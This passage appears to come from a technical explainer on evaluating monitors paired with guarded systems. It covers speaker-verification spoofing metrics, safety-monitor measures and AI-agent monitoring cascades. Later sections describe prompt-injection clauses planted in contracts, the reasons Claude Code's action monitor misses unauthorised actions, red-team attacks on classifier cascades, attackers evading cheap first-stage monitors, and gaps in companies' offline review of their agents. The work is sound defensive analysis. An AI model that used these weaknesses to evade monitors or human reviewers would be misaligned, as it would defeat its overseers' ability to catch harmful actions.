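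The developer needs a set of labelled outputs, called a calibration set. To limit false alarms to 5%, the simpler version of the method uses the most sensitive threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most 5%, where k is the number of false alarms among n safe outputs. With 200 safe outputs, that allows nine false alarms. The false alarm rate on new outputs will then be at most 5% when averaged over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, though it could exceed 5% for any one set. A stricter version keeps the rate below 5% for, say, 95% of possible calibration sets, and allows only three false alarms in 200.

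The method can limit misses instead, but a single threshold can't generally limit both error rates. Because the labels describe what the guarded model produced, a limit on misses also limits how often the model and the monitor both fail. In a test on mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 10% of the answers wrong and an old Mistral model got 74% wrong. If the monitor misses at most 10% of wrong answers, then at most 1% of all Haiku's answers and 7.4% of Mistral's are both wrong and unflagged.

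In the experiments, error rates mostly stayed within their limits, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that the monitor is useful. The monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset, where it used a verifier trained for the task. On another dataset, with a general-purpose verifier, it caught fewer than 80%, however many false alarms the researchers allowed.

All of this assumes that the calibration outputs are exchangeable with those in deployment, roughly as if a single pool of outputs had been split at random between the two. That is plausible for false alarms if the developer samples recent ordinary traffic. It is much less plausible for misses, because attackers can adapt to the monitor.

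*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports a clear failure of this assumption. For a monitor on a simulated agent, 100 harmless calibration cases were enough to limit false alarms to 10% with 95% confidence, but the false alarm rate on the test cases was 18.7%. If both sets had come from the same distribution, a rate that high would have had less than a 0.2% chance of occurring.

Small samples are a separate obstacle. To show with 95% confidence that a false alarm rate is below 5%, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, even if the monitor flags none of them. To show that it is below 1%, the developer needs at least 299. Akinrele and Gowda's validation set had 41 harmless prompts, which could show at best that the rate was below about 7%. Repeated attempts at the same task don't count as independent cases.

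How a developer can respond to a change in traffic depends on what changed. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough. It finds that reweighting the old data can correct for a known change in base rates, though the system then answers fewer requests. If similar-looking requests start to have different correct answers, reweighting doesn't help and the developer needs new labels. A check on 2,000 cases detected a small change of this kind only 11.3% of the time, so the old threshold may stay in use long after its guarantee has stopped holding.

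### What to report

An evaluation of a monitor should state the threshold and describe the data used to choose it: where the cases came from, how many were good and bad, and which version of the guarded system produced them. It should give both the actual cost at that threshold and the minimum cost. If there were too few cases to support any threshold at the promised false alarm rate, the evaluator should report that. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* does this for a second agent, which had only 23 independent harmless cases, so no threshold qualified and the monitor raised no alarms.

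The evaluator should also obtain the error rates by applying the threshold, not by interpolating them from a curve. Xiao found that the error rates for all 21 published configurations of the email guardrail had been interpolated, and that applying the stated thresholds changed the false alarm rate in 19 of them.

A developer who knows both the minimum and actual costs can tell what to fix. T05's minimum cost was close to that of a perfect countermeasure, but its actual cost was 0.3260, so a bank using it should look for better calibration data before paying for a better detector. A bank using T28 on replayed speech would gain almost nothing from a new threshold.

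## Other ways to score the pair

Computing the t-DCF requires agreed costs, assumed base rates and separate error rates for the two systems. Sometimes one of these is missing, for example because people disagree about the costs or because the system and its monitor are too closely combined to test separately. Researchers have proposed other joint scores that need less or different information.

### An equal error rate for two systems

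In *t-EER*, Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023) extended the equal error rate to a verifier and a countermeasure working together. They still recommend stating costs and base rates openly, but accept that these values can be hard to choose or feel arbitrary, and that many researchers will keep using equal error rates.

Let R be the share of targets a pair rejects, AN the share of nontargets it accepts, and AS the share of spoofs it accepts. As in the t-DCF, these three error rates come from multiplying the two systems' separate rates, which assumes that the systems' errors are independent.

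A single detector has one threshold, and usually only one setting makes its two error rates equal. With a pair, for any verifier threshold that isn't too strict, there is a countermeasure threshold at which R equals the average acceptance rate for nontargets and spoofs together. Many combinations of the two thresholds therefore make these rates equal, and each gives its own error rate. These combinations also depend on the mix of nontargets and spoofs in the test. The table gives three invented settings that all make the rates equal when the test has as many spoofs as nontargets.

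| Setting | R | AN | AS | Average of AN and AS, half spoofs | Average, 80% spoofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict verifier, lenient countermeasure | 8% | 2% | 14% | 8% | 11.6% |
| Balanced | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Lenient verifier, strict countermeasure | 9% | 16% | 2% | 9% | 4.8% |

When 80% are spoofs, only the balanced setting still qualifies, because nontargets and spoofs get in equally often there and their proportions make no difference. Kinnunen and colleagues report the error rate at this point, where R = AN = AS, and call it the concurrent tandem equal error rate (t-EER).

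In one of their tests, the verifier had an equal error rate of 1.63% against ordinary impostors but 30.74% against spoofs. The countermeasure's equal error rate was 0.67%, and the t-EER for the pair was 2.28%. With suitable thresholds, the pair would therefore turn away 2.28% of customers and let in 2.28% of each kind of impostor.

The t-EER can also correct a ranking based on scoring countermeasures alone. Of two countermeasures supplied with the 2021 challenge, B4 had a lower equal error rate on its own than B3 (8.66% against 9.26%). But when each was paired with the challenge's verifier, B3 had the lower t-EER (9.37% against 10.34%) and the lower t-DCF.

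The t-EER still trades one kind of error against another, even though it leaves out costs. In the imaginary bank, 94% of callers are customers and 5% are spoofs, so at equal error rates the bank turns away about 19 customers for every spoof it accepts. The t-EER uses the same thresholds whether a successful fraud costs ten times or ten thousand times as much as a lost customer. The bank might do much better with other thresholds, and a different pair of systems might be best at those thresholds. Kinnunen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that the t-EER, like a minimum cost, relies on thresholds chosen using the test answers.

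An AI agent usually has no threshold of its own to adjust. A developer could still find the monitor threshold at which the share of bad cases that end in harm equals the share of legitimate tasks lost. But when attacks are rare, that setting has the same drawback as it does for the bank.

### Counting only the final decisions

The t-DCF and t-EER both require separate scores from the verifier and the countermeasure. Many newer speech systems can't provide them, because one model does both jobs or because a further model merges information from the two parts before anything is accepted or rejected. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, proposed an architecture-agnostic detection cost function that works for all of these designs:

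a-DCF = T × cT × R + N × cN × AN + S × cS × AS

The a-DCF uses the same shares of trials and the same costs as the t-DCF, but R, AN and AS come from running the complete system on each trial and counting its final decisions. This avoids the independence assumption, since the counts already include any overlap between the parts' failures. The usual normalised form uses the divisor described earlier for comparing pairs with different verifiers. Finding the minimum a-DCF also requires a final score with an adjustable threshold.

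Shim and colleagues compared eight systems, only one of which had the separable design that the t-DCF requires. The ranking of two of the single-model systems, S1 and S2, depended on how common spoofs were. S1 was better at detecting spoofs, and S2 was better at telling speakers apart. S1 had the lower normalised cost when spoofs made up 5% of trials (0.0222 against 0.0268), but S2 had the lower cost when they made up 1% (0.0417 against 0.0578).

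An older score for such systems, the SASV-EER (for spoofing-aware speaker verification), puts nontargets and spoofs into one group and computes an ordinary equal error rate. It ranks S1 slightly ahead, but this ranking depends on how many spoofs the test contains. The verifier with equal error rates of 1.63% and 30.74% could get almost any score in between, depending on the mix of nontargets and spoofs. Shim and colleagues strongly discourage using the SASV-EER, but *ELEAT-SAGA* (2026) still reports it next to the minimum a-DCF.

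### What happened in ASVspoof 5

The 2024 challenge had one track for countermeasures alone and another for complete speaker verification systems. The second track's main metric was the minimum a-DCF, computed with the imaginary bank's costs and base rates. If a team also submitted separate verifier and countermeasure scores, the organisers calculated the t-DCF and t-EER too.

The organisers' verifier scored 0.6869 with no countermeasure. Adding one of the challenge's standard countermeasures lowered this only to 0.6806, so it barely helped against the new attacks. The winning team, T45, reached 0.2814 using only the challenge's training data and 0.0756 with outside data and pretrained models. All the top entries combined a verifier with a countermeasure, although among the baselines, a single model beat the combined system.

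The other entries ranked differently under the three metrics. The table shows the five teams that ranked just below T45 when outside data was allowed. T45 didn't submit separate scores.

| Team | Minimum a-DCF | Minimum t-DCF | t-EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| T39 | **0.1156** | 0.4584 | **4.32%** |
| T36 | 0.1203 | 0.4291 | 4.54% |
| T06 | 0.1295 | 0.4372 | 5.43% |
| T29 | 0.1410 | 0.4690 | 5.48% |
| T23 | 0.1492 | **0.4075** | 4.63% |

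T23 had the best t-DCF of the five but the worst a-DCF. The two metrics were computed on different pairs. For the t-DCF, the organisers replaced each team's verifier with their own, as in earlier challenges, while the a-DCF used each team's final scores. T23 may have built an excellent countermeasure but a weaker verifier, or combined the two badly. A bank buying the complete product should use the a-DCF, and a bank that wants a countermeasure for its existing verifier would learn more from the t-DCF.

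A single a-DCF can also hide large differences between attacks. *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024) gives results by attack for an entry whose overall scores match T45's exactly. With only the challenge's training data, the entry's a-DCF ranged from 0.0839 for one voice conversion method to 0.6304 for YourTTS, a pretrained speech generator. The second-worst result was 0.5087, for MaryTTS, the open-source program that fooled verifiers in the 2015 challenge. With outside data, the a-DCF for MaryTTS fell to 0.0666, but for YourTTS it was still 0.1974, more than twice that of any other attack.

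In the countermeasure track, a low minimum cost did not guarantee a low actual cost. T45 also won there when outside data was allowed, with a minimum cost of 0.0750, but its actual cost was 1.0000, as bad as passing everything. According to *ASVspoof 5*, the top systems produced scores between 0 and 1 instead of the log-likelihood ratios that the preset threshold assumed. All their scores were above the threshold, so every spoof passed. The same thing happened to 14 of the 34 entries in that part of the track. Calibrating the scores would probably have fixed this.

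### Comparing the system with and without its monitor

Guerin and colleagues took a different approach in 2022, in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. They give each case a safety score and a score for how well the system carried out its task, and compare these scores under different conditions:

safety gain = average of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)

residual hazard = average of (safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor)

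availability cost = average of (task score without the monitor − task score with it)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard without a monitor. Monitor B from the earlier example prevents 277 of 310 harmful outcomes per million cases and stops 9,990 legitimate tasks. If each harmful outcome lowers the safety score from 1 to 0 and each stopped task lowers the task score from 1 to 0, B has a safety gain of 0.000277, a residual hazard of 0.000033 and an availability cost of 0.00999. Multiplying the residual hazard by 1,000 (the cost of harm in that example) and adding the availability cost gives 0.043, the same expected cost as before.

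The three measures separate the quantities that the tandem cost adds together, so readers can apply their own costs. Each measure is still an average over the test set, so it depends on the base rate of attacks in that set. If half the test cases are attacks, the evaluator has to reweight the results to estimate performance in ordinary use.

The scores can also cover a whole run instead of a single decision. For example, Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an automatic braking system and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, rain and sun glare. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next.

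| How they scored the monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the pedestrian detector, image by image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time, over the whole run | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors when scored image by image, and it rarely interfered when the detector was right. Over whole runs, however, it prevented only half of the accidents and eliminated most of the driving. Each run ended at the first emergency stop, so one false alarm removed all the remaining driving time. Prompt-injection detectors have the same problem when a single flag blocks an agent's whole task.

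False alarms can even cause harm. In another experiment, a drone that had lost its position needed somewhere to land, and a monitor rechecked each possible landing area at higher resolution. When the researchers scored how it classified landing areas, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. When they scored the place where the drone came down, the safety gain was only 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212. Rejecting a safe area may leave the drone with no better option than opening a parachute wherever it is. The adapted tandem cost would count that rejection as a lost task unless someone added its danger as a separate cost.

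### Three monitors for aircraft landing

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used these measures to test monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The 2,212 test images were synthetic and showed 79 runways that weren't in the training data. The researchers counted an error when the network missed the runway, drew its outline too inaccurately or detected a runway that wasn't there, which happened on 20.2% of the images.

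They tried three monitors. The position check rejected an image if the aircraft's location or angle was outside the range for a normal landing. The unusual-image detector measured brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values compared with the training set. The internal check used the network's activations to reject detections that didn't resemble the network's correct detections from training.

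| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Good images rejected per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position check | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 3.5 |
| Unusual-image detector | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 3.7 |
| Internal check | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 1.7 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 3.2 |

The last column is derived from the published figures. Discarding images at random would reject about four good images for every error caught, so the position check and the unusual-image detector were barely better than chance on this test set. The internal check was clearly better, probably because it was the only one of the three with any information about the network. The position check may still be worth having, since it is meant to keep the network within the conditions it was designed for, whether or not the network would have failed outside them.

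The researchers then added brightness changes, blur, fog and noise to the test images. In the heaviest fog, the network was still right on about 71% of the images, but the unusual-image detector rejected 94% of the images the network got right. The detector compares an image only with the training data, so it can't account for what the network can handle. Fog changes the overall look of an image a lot, but the runway can remain clear enough to find. An anomaly detector for language models similarly flagged nearly all harmless conversations in Swahili.

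The opposite can happen too. With medium frosted-glass blur, the network failed on 38.6% of the images, but most of them still looked normal by the detector's four measurements. The detector rejected 19.4% of the images, and only 31% of those were errors, so rejecting the same number at random would have caught more errors.

Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare in practice. But how rare they are depends on the airport, and fog is not unusual. They also concede that, even on normal images, these monitors reject too many for use in a safety-critical system.

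### Choosing a metric

| Metric | Costs needed? | Base rates needed? | Access to both parts? | Same test cases for both parts? | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-DCF | Yes | Yes | Error rates for each part | No, if errors are independent | Overlap between the two systems' failures |
| t-EER | No | No | Scores from each part | No, if errors are independent | The same overlap, and how much each error matters |
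| a-DCF | Yes | Yes | No, final decisions are enough | Yes, the complete system handles every case | Which part failed, and whether the monitor helps |
| Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost | Only to compare harms or tasks of different sizes | Yes, through the mix of test cases | The tester must be able to switch the monitor off | Yes, with and without the monitor | Whether the added safety is worth the lost work |

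The a-DCF is the best choice for an agent whose monitor can't be separated from it. The agent might be a single model trained both to do the work and to refuse harmful requests, or a hosted service with filters that customers can't see or switch off. A customer can still count outcomes:

T × cT × share of legitimate tasks lost + the sum over all kinds k of Bk × Hk × share of bad cases that end in harm

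Suppose one case in 1,000 is an attack and one instance of harm is as bad as 1,000 lost tasks. Agent X loses 3% of legitimate tasks and does harm in 0.5% of attacks, for an expected loss equivalent to about 0.035 tasks per case. Agent Y loses 1% and does harm in 2%, for an expected loss of about 0.030, so Y is slightly better. If harm were twice as bad, X would be better (0.040 against 0.050). The customer doesn't need a threshold or any knowledge of how the agents work, but can't tell from these scores whether X loses tasks because its filters are too strict or because the model is bad at the job.

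Unnormalised cost is a safer way to compare such agents. In speech, the divisor includes the cost of a system that accepts everyone. The equivalent agent would do harm in every bad case, so a reasonably resistant agent would score well relative to it even if its monitor did nothing.

### Training for the joint score

If a joint score is the right way to grade a pair, a developer may also want to train the pair to improve that score. Standard training methods adjust a model by calculating how a tiny change in each of its internal settings would affect the score. Error counts don't work for this, because a tiny change usually leaves every decision the same. Instead, a developer can replace each yes-or-no decision with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold, so the joint score changes gradually as the underlying scores do.

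Anssi Kanervisto and colleagues trained a verifier and a countermeasure to minimize the t-DCF in 2022, and Oğuzhan Kurnaz and colleagues later trained systems to minimize the a-DCF. Both groups reported lower joint detection costs than with ordinary training.

Training on the smoothed joint cost should bring a gain because it concentrates on the spoofs that the verifier would let through, whereas ordinary training also works on those the verifier would have stopped. For a spoof, this cost is proportional to the countermeasure's acceptance multiplied by the verifier's. If the verifier accepts one spoof with a value of 0.85 and another with a value of 0.01, the same reduction in the countermeasure's acceptance lowers the cost 85 times as much on the first.

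The same weighting is risky because the countermeasure learns little about attacks that the current verifier resists. The assistant in the earlier example falls for 60% of refined attacks and 2% of crude ones, and faces 500 of each per million cases. If joint training produces a monitor that misses 5% of the refined attacks and 50% of the crude ones, it lets through 20 harmful outcomes, compared with 33 for monitor B. But if a new version of the assistant also falls for 60% of crude attacks, the jointly trained monitor lets through 165, compared with 120 for B.

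The pair may also learn the peculiarities of the attacks in its training data and do poorly against new ones. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) uses the ASVspoof 5 data, in which the training spoofs come from eight text-to-speech methods. The final test has 16 other attacks, including voice conversion and recordings altered specifically to fool the verifier or the countermeasure. A good result on that test is evidence that joint training has taught the pair something more general, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone replaced the verifier. A developer would have to check that by testing the trained countermeasure behind verifiers it hadn't trained with.

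## Cascades with several monitors and human reviewers

A company whose agents take millions of actions can't have a person check them all, and even checking them all with an AI monitor may cost too much. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every request with an equally capable model could double the running cost. The usual solution is a cascade, in which a cheap monitor screens everything, a stronger one checks what the first flagged, and a person reviews what the second also flagged. The company responds to a case only if the reviewer confirms it.

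Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Harmful actions | Good actions |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the cheap monitor (95% of harmful, 5% of good) | 95 | 49,995 |
| Also flagged by the strong monitor (90% and 2% of those) | 85.5 | 1,000 |
| Confirmed by reviewers (80% of the harmful ones) | 68.4 | none, we assume |

The reviewers see about 1,085 cases, of which 8% are harmful. Each stage catches at least 80% of the harmful actions that reach it, but the cascade as a whole misses 31.6% of harmful actions, which is the miss rate used in the joint cost formula.

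Adding a stage to a cascade like this can't catch anything new, because each later stage receives only what the earlier ones flagged. It removes false alarms but adds misses. A fourth stage that flagged 90% of the harmful actions it received would lower the total caught from 68 to 62. Extra monitors catch more only if each can trigger a response by itself, as Claude Code's probe for planted instructions and its action monitor can.

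Improving a cascade's weakest stage usually helps most. If the reviewers confirmed 90% of the harmful actions instead of 80%, the overall detection rate would rise by almost nine percentage points. Raising the cheap monitor's detection rate from 95% to 99% would add only three.

### Measuring each stage on the cases it receives

Multiplying 95%, 90% and 80% gives the correct total because each rate is measured only on the harmful actions that reached that stage. A rate from a standalone test is measured on a different set of cases and can differ substantially, especially for false alarms.

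Multiplying the two monitors' false positive rates can underestimate how many good actions reach the reviewers, because different monitors often flag the same actions. Suppose the strong monitor flags 0.1% of good actions when a developer tests it by itself. Multiplying that by the cheap monitor's 5% gives an estimate of about 50 good actions reaching the reviewers. If the cheap monitor flags every good action that the strong one would flag, about 1,000 reach them, twenty times the estimate. This is the case in the table, where the strong monitor flags 2% of the good actions it receives.

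Kramár and colleagues' results suggest that real monitors behave this way. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14.09% of harmless security questions, such as how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. If a monitor that uses little compute screened prompts first, it would probably remove most of the ordinary ones and pass many of the security questions on to Gemini.

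Harmful cases can become easier to catch from one stage to the next. The first monitor is likely to flag the more blatant attacks, so the stronger monitor after it may catch a larger share of these than of attacks overall. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, a cascade in which both must flag an attack misses between 10%, when they miss the same attacks, and 20%, when they miss entirely different ones. Shared failures are therefore less of a problem between the stages of a cascade than between a guarded system and its monitor.

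### Cascades with published results

The false alarm rate of 0.4% and the miss rate of 17% given earlier for Claude Code's action monitor describe a two-stage cascade. Both stages use the same language model, which reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. At first it answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, the model examines the action again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic published results for the quick check and for the whole cascade:

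| | Good actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real unauthorised actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Whole cascade | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

These figures imply that the reasoning stage blocks about 5% of the good actions it receives, about 89% of the real unauthorised ones and 96% of the synthetic thefts. On both sets of harmful actions, the reasoning stage causes more misses than the cruder first stage. The difference is only about two cases among the 52 real actions, but the larger synthetic set shows the same pattern.

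In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user, for example, had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) but hadn't mentioned overwriting the project's history. Making the quick check more sensitive wouldn't help with such cases, since it already passes them on to the second check. Claude Code also has rules that let some actions skip both checks, including edits to files in the project folder, and any harmful ones would add to the misses.

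A company might also use AI to check contracts drafted by the other party, which could plant text in them to mislead the AI. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, inserted such text into real commercial contracts. One clause, in ordinary legal language, told any AI reviewer to record that the contract contained no commitments about service levels. Claude Haiku 4.5, a mid-priced model, screened each contract in chunks and passed anything suspicious to the more expensive Opus 4.8.

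The cascade caught 90.0% of the planted instructions and flagged none of the clean contracts, at less than a sixth of the cost of running Opus on everything. Haiku alone caught the same share of attacks, so the 10% that the cascade missed must be attacks that Haiku never passed on. But Haiku also flagged 80% of the contracts that contained a harmless request to AI readers, such as to include the contract's effective date in any summary. Opus cleared all of these contracts and still flagged every attack that Haiku had passed on.

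A cheaper alternative was to use Haiku alone and ignore any flag in which it was less than 95% confident, but this caught only 84.4% of the attacks and still flagged 65% of the harmless requests. The cascade has a weakness with planted clauses that give no instruction and only claim that lawyers have already settled a question. Haiku caught more of these than Opus did, so Opus presumably cleared some that Haiku had flagged correctly.

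The first stage can cost almost nothing if it reuses computation that the guarded model has already done. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tried this for requests about biological weapons. Some of their cheap monitors were probes on the guarded model's internal activations. Another was a copy of the model in which they had retrained only the last layer, so that it shared all the earlier computation. A full-sized classifier then checked whatever the cheap monitor passed on. They calculated the cost as follows:

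cost per case = cost of the cheap monitor + share passed on × cost of the strong monitor

The share of cases passed to the strong monitor counts only harmless cases, because they make up nearly all traffic. If a probe costs 0.1% as much as the strong monitor and passes on 5% of cases, the cascade costs 5.1% as much as running the strong monitor on everything. In the experiment, the best cheap monitors cut the cost more than tenfold with no significant loss in the cascade's accuracy.

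At some settings, the cascade was slightly more accurate than the strong monitor alone. The researchers think this happened because the cheap and strong monitors made different mistakes. If the cheap monitor discards only the cases it scores lowest, it removes many harmless cases that the strong monitor would have flagged and very few harmful ones.

Attackers could undo this advantage. Nobody in the study was trying to fool these particular monitors, and an attack that fools the cheap monitor never reaches the strong one. If attackers in the million-action example disguised harmful actions so that the cheap monitor flagged only 20% of them, the cascade would catch 14 of 100 harmful actions, even if the strong monitor and the reviewers performed as well as before.

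In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack the complete cascades they built to guard Claude models. In one version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per input as the strong one and passed on about 10% of traffic. Because the first classifier runs on everything, its share works out to about 77% of the total compute. The researchers replaced it with a probe in the final version, which cut compute by a factor of eight.

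The final version ran on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the next stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, fewer than one in 100 of the cases the probe sent on. The 0.05% may include some real attacks, so it isn't quite a false alarm rate.

The attack tests also measured the whole system. In about 198,000 attempts, paid testers found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Better attacks may still exist. Against the version with the more expensive first stage, the same testers had found no attack that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme later did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

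Kramár and colleagues used a different kind of cascade, in which the probe passes prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores by itself and sends only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The error was a weighted average that counted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses, so it already resembled an expected cost.

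### Setting an alarm for the person behind it

Designers of aircraft cockpits and power stations faced the same problem, with an automatic alarm in place of the AI monitor and an operator in place of the reviewer. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the alarm and the operator as one detection system in which both receive noisy, partly overlapping information about whether something is wrong. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold doesn't give the best results for the pair, and that taking the operator's workload into account could improve those results a lot.

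A false alarm does less damage when a human reviewer can dismiss it, which favours a more sensitive threshold. But a more sensitive threshold also produces more alarms, which leaves reviewers less time and attention for each one. They may also learn to ignore the alarms if most are false.

The table uses the million-action example to show how this changes the choice of threshold, comparing three thresholds for the strong monitor with the cheap monitor unchanged. The shares that reviewers confirm are invented, on the assumption that reviewers do better work when they have fewer cases.

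| Threshold for the strong monitor | Harmful actions sent to reviewers | Good actions sent to reviewers | Share of harmful actions confirmed | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92 | 5,000 | 60% | 55 |
| Middle | 85.5 | 1,000 | 80% | 68 |
| High | 76 | 250 | 95% | 72 |

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the low threshold is the best of the three for the monitors alone but the worst once the reviewers are included. It sends the reviewers the largest number of harmful actions, but they overlook so many that fewer are caught in the end. The monitors miss ten more harmful actions at the high threshold than at the middle one, but the reviewers catch enough additional ones to more than offset this.

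The result depends on how quickly reviewers get worse as their workload grows. If they still confirmed more than about 78% of the harmful actions at the low threshold, that threshold would catch the most. A developer therefore has to measure how well reviewers perform at the workload they will actually have.

### How people respond to frequent prompts and false alarms

Anthropic tested how carefully people check an agent's actions in a study with 1,053 paid testers. They used Claude Code in a test environment and approved or rejected its requests for permission. In each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it only 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's action monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

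| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Monitor allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If Claude Code let people overrule the monitor's blocks, and people behaved like these testers, the pair would stop only the 137 commands that both blocked, compared with 937 for the monitor alone. If either one could block a command, the pair would stop 943, only six more than the monitor alone.

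Reviewers in a real cascade would probably do better than this. The testers saw a long run of mostly routine requests, with nothing marking any of them as suspicious, and they weren't protecting their own code. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was making automatic checks the default. But the results suggest that attention fades. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this drop could be due to differences in which testers reached that many requests, for example if hasty testers got through more.

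Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve, so they are willing to object when the questions are fewer and more important.

Alarm researchers call the loss of trust that follows many false alarms the cry-wolf effect. They distinguish compliance, responding when the alarm sounds, from reliance, assuming all is well when it doesn't. False alarms reduce compliance, and misses reduce reliance. Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* states that Sorkin and Woods's analysis implies an alarm helps a person only if its false alarm rate is fairly low.

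Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments in 2007 point partly the other way. Student pilots kept a cursor on a target, a task much like flying, while an imperfect alert warned them of possible collisions with other aircraft. The alert made as many misses as false alarms in one experiment and four times as many false alarms as misses in the other. Pilots complied less with the second, more sensitive alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the flying task, since people have to keep checking for themselves when an alert misses a lot.

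This probably doesn't apply to a monitor that looks for rare misbehaviour. About half of the aircraft in the experiments were on a collision course, so even the more sensitive alert was right about 72% of the time. But in the million-action example, only 8% of the cases that reach reviewers are harmful. Two of the dedicated contract-screening detectors that Heimann and colleagues tested flagged more than 90% of ordinary contracts, so a lawyer using either one would soon have little reason to read its warnings.

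### What companies report about their own cascades

Anthropic and OpenAI use cascades to check on the agents they use internally. Monitors read transcripts after the agents have acted, which the companies call offline monitoring, and people review some of what the monitors flag. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends that companies publish the share of agents' outputs that monitors read, the share of test attacks that monitors send to human review, the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection.

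These are most of the ingredients of the miss rate in a joint score:

share of attacks caught in time = share monitored × share sent to review × share escalated × share caught soon enough

If the million-action cascade covers 90% of agents' work, it catches 62% of all harmful actions, assuming that harm is no more common in the other 10%. If a quarter of those catches come too late to prevent the harm, the cascade catches 46% in time.

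GovAI adds that the middle two numbers mean little unless the test attacks resemble what a misbehaving agent would really do. A joint score would also need the number of harmless transcripts sent to review, which isn't on GovAI's list and determines how much time the cascade takes and how tired the reviewers get. The list also omits how often agents attempt something harmful and how bad the results would be.

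The two companies' publications fall well short of the recommendations. The table draws on GovAI and on *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation company Apollo Research.

| Measurement | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Share monitored | Nearly all activity, but only on its most-used internal platform | "Most" settings where it uses its frontier models |
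| Share of test attacks sent to review | Only how often monitors flag them at first | Not published |
| Share escalated by reviewers | Not published | Not published |
| Delay | Review almost always within a week | Times for individual incidents |

Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

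Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's published figures that its monitors process roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and flag about 100,000. Further automatic filters and summaries reduce these to about 50 that a person reads, or one flagged transcript in 2,000. Even with monitors that flagged every attack, the cascade would catch few of them if the filters discarded most. Anthropic has acknowledged that it didn't test the summarising and human review steps extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

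A large incident could also overwhelm such a small review stage. If it sent 5,000 transcripts to reviewers who clear 50 a week, they would need almost two years to finish, although a company would presumably bring in more people.

A run can also continue long after a monitor flags it. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. GovAI's measure covers the delay only up to detection. Pistillo and colleagues would count the time until someone has dealt with the problem, which is closer to what a joint score should measure.

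They also propose testing the whole cascade directly. A company would plant flaws in its agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and count how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. Airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto the X-ray screens that staff watch. The test would give the miss rate for the monitored work without multiplying separate figures. If the company also recorded which stage missed each planted flaw, it would know which stage to improve.

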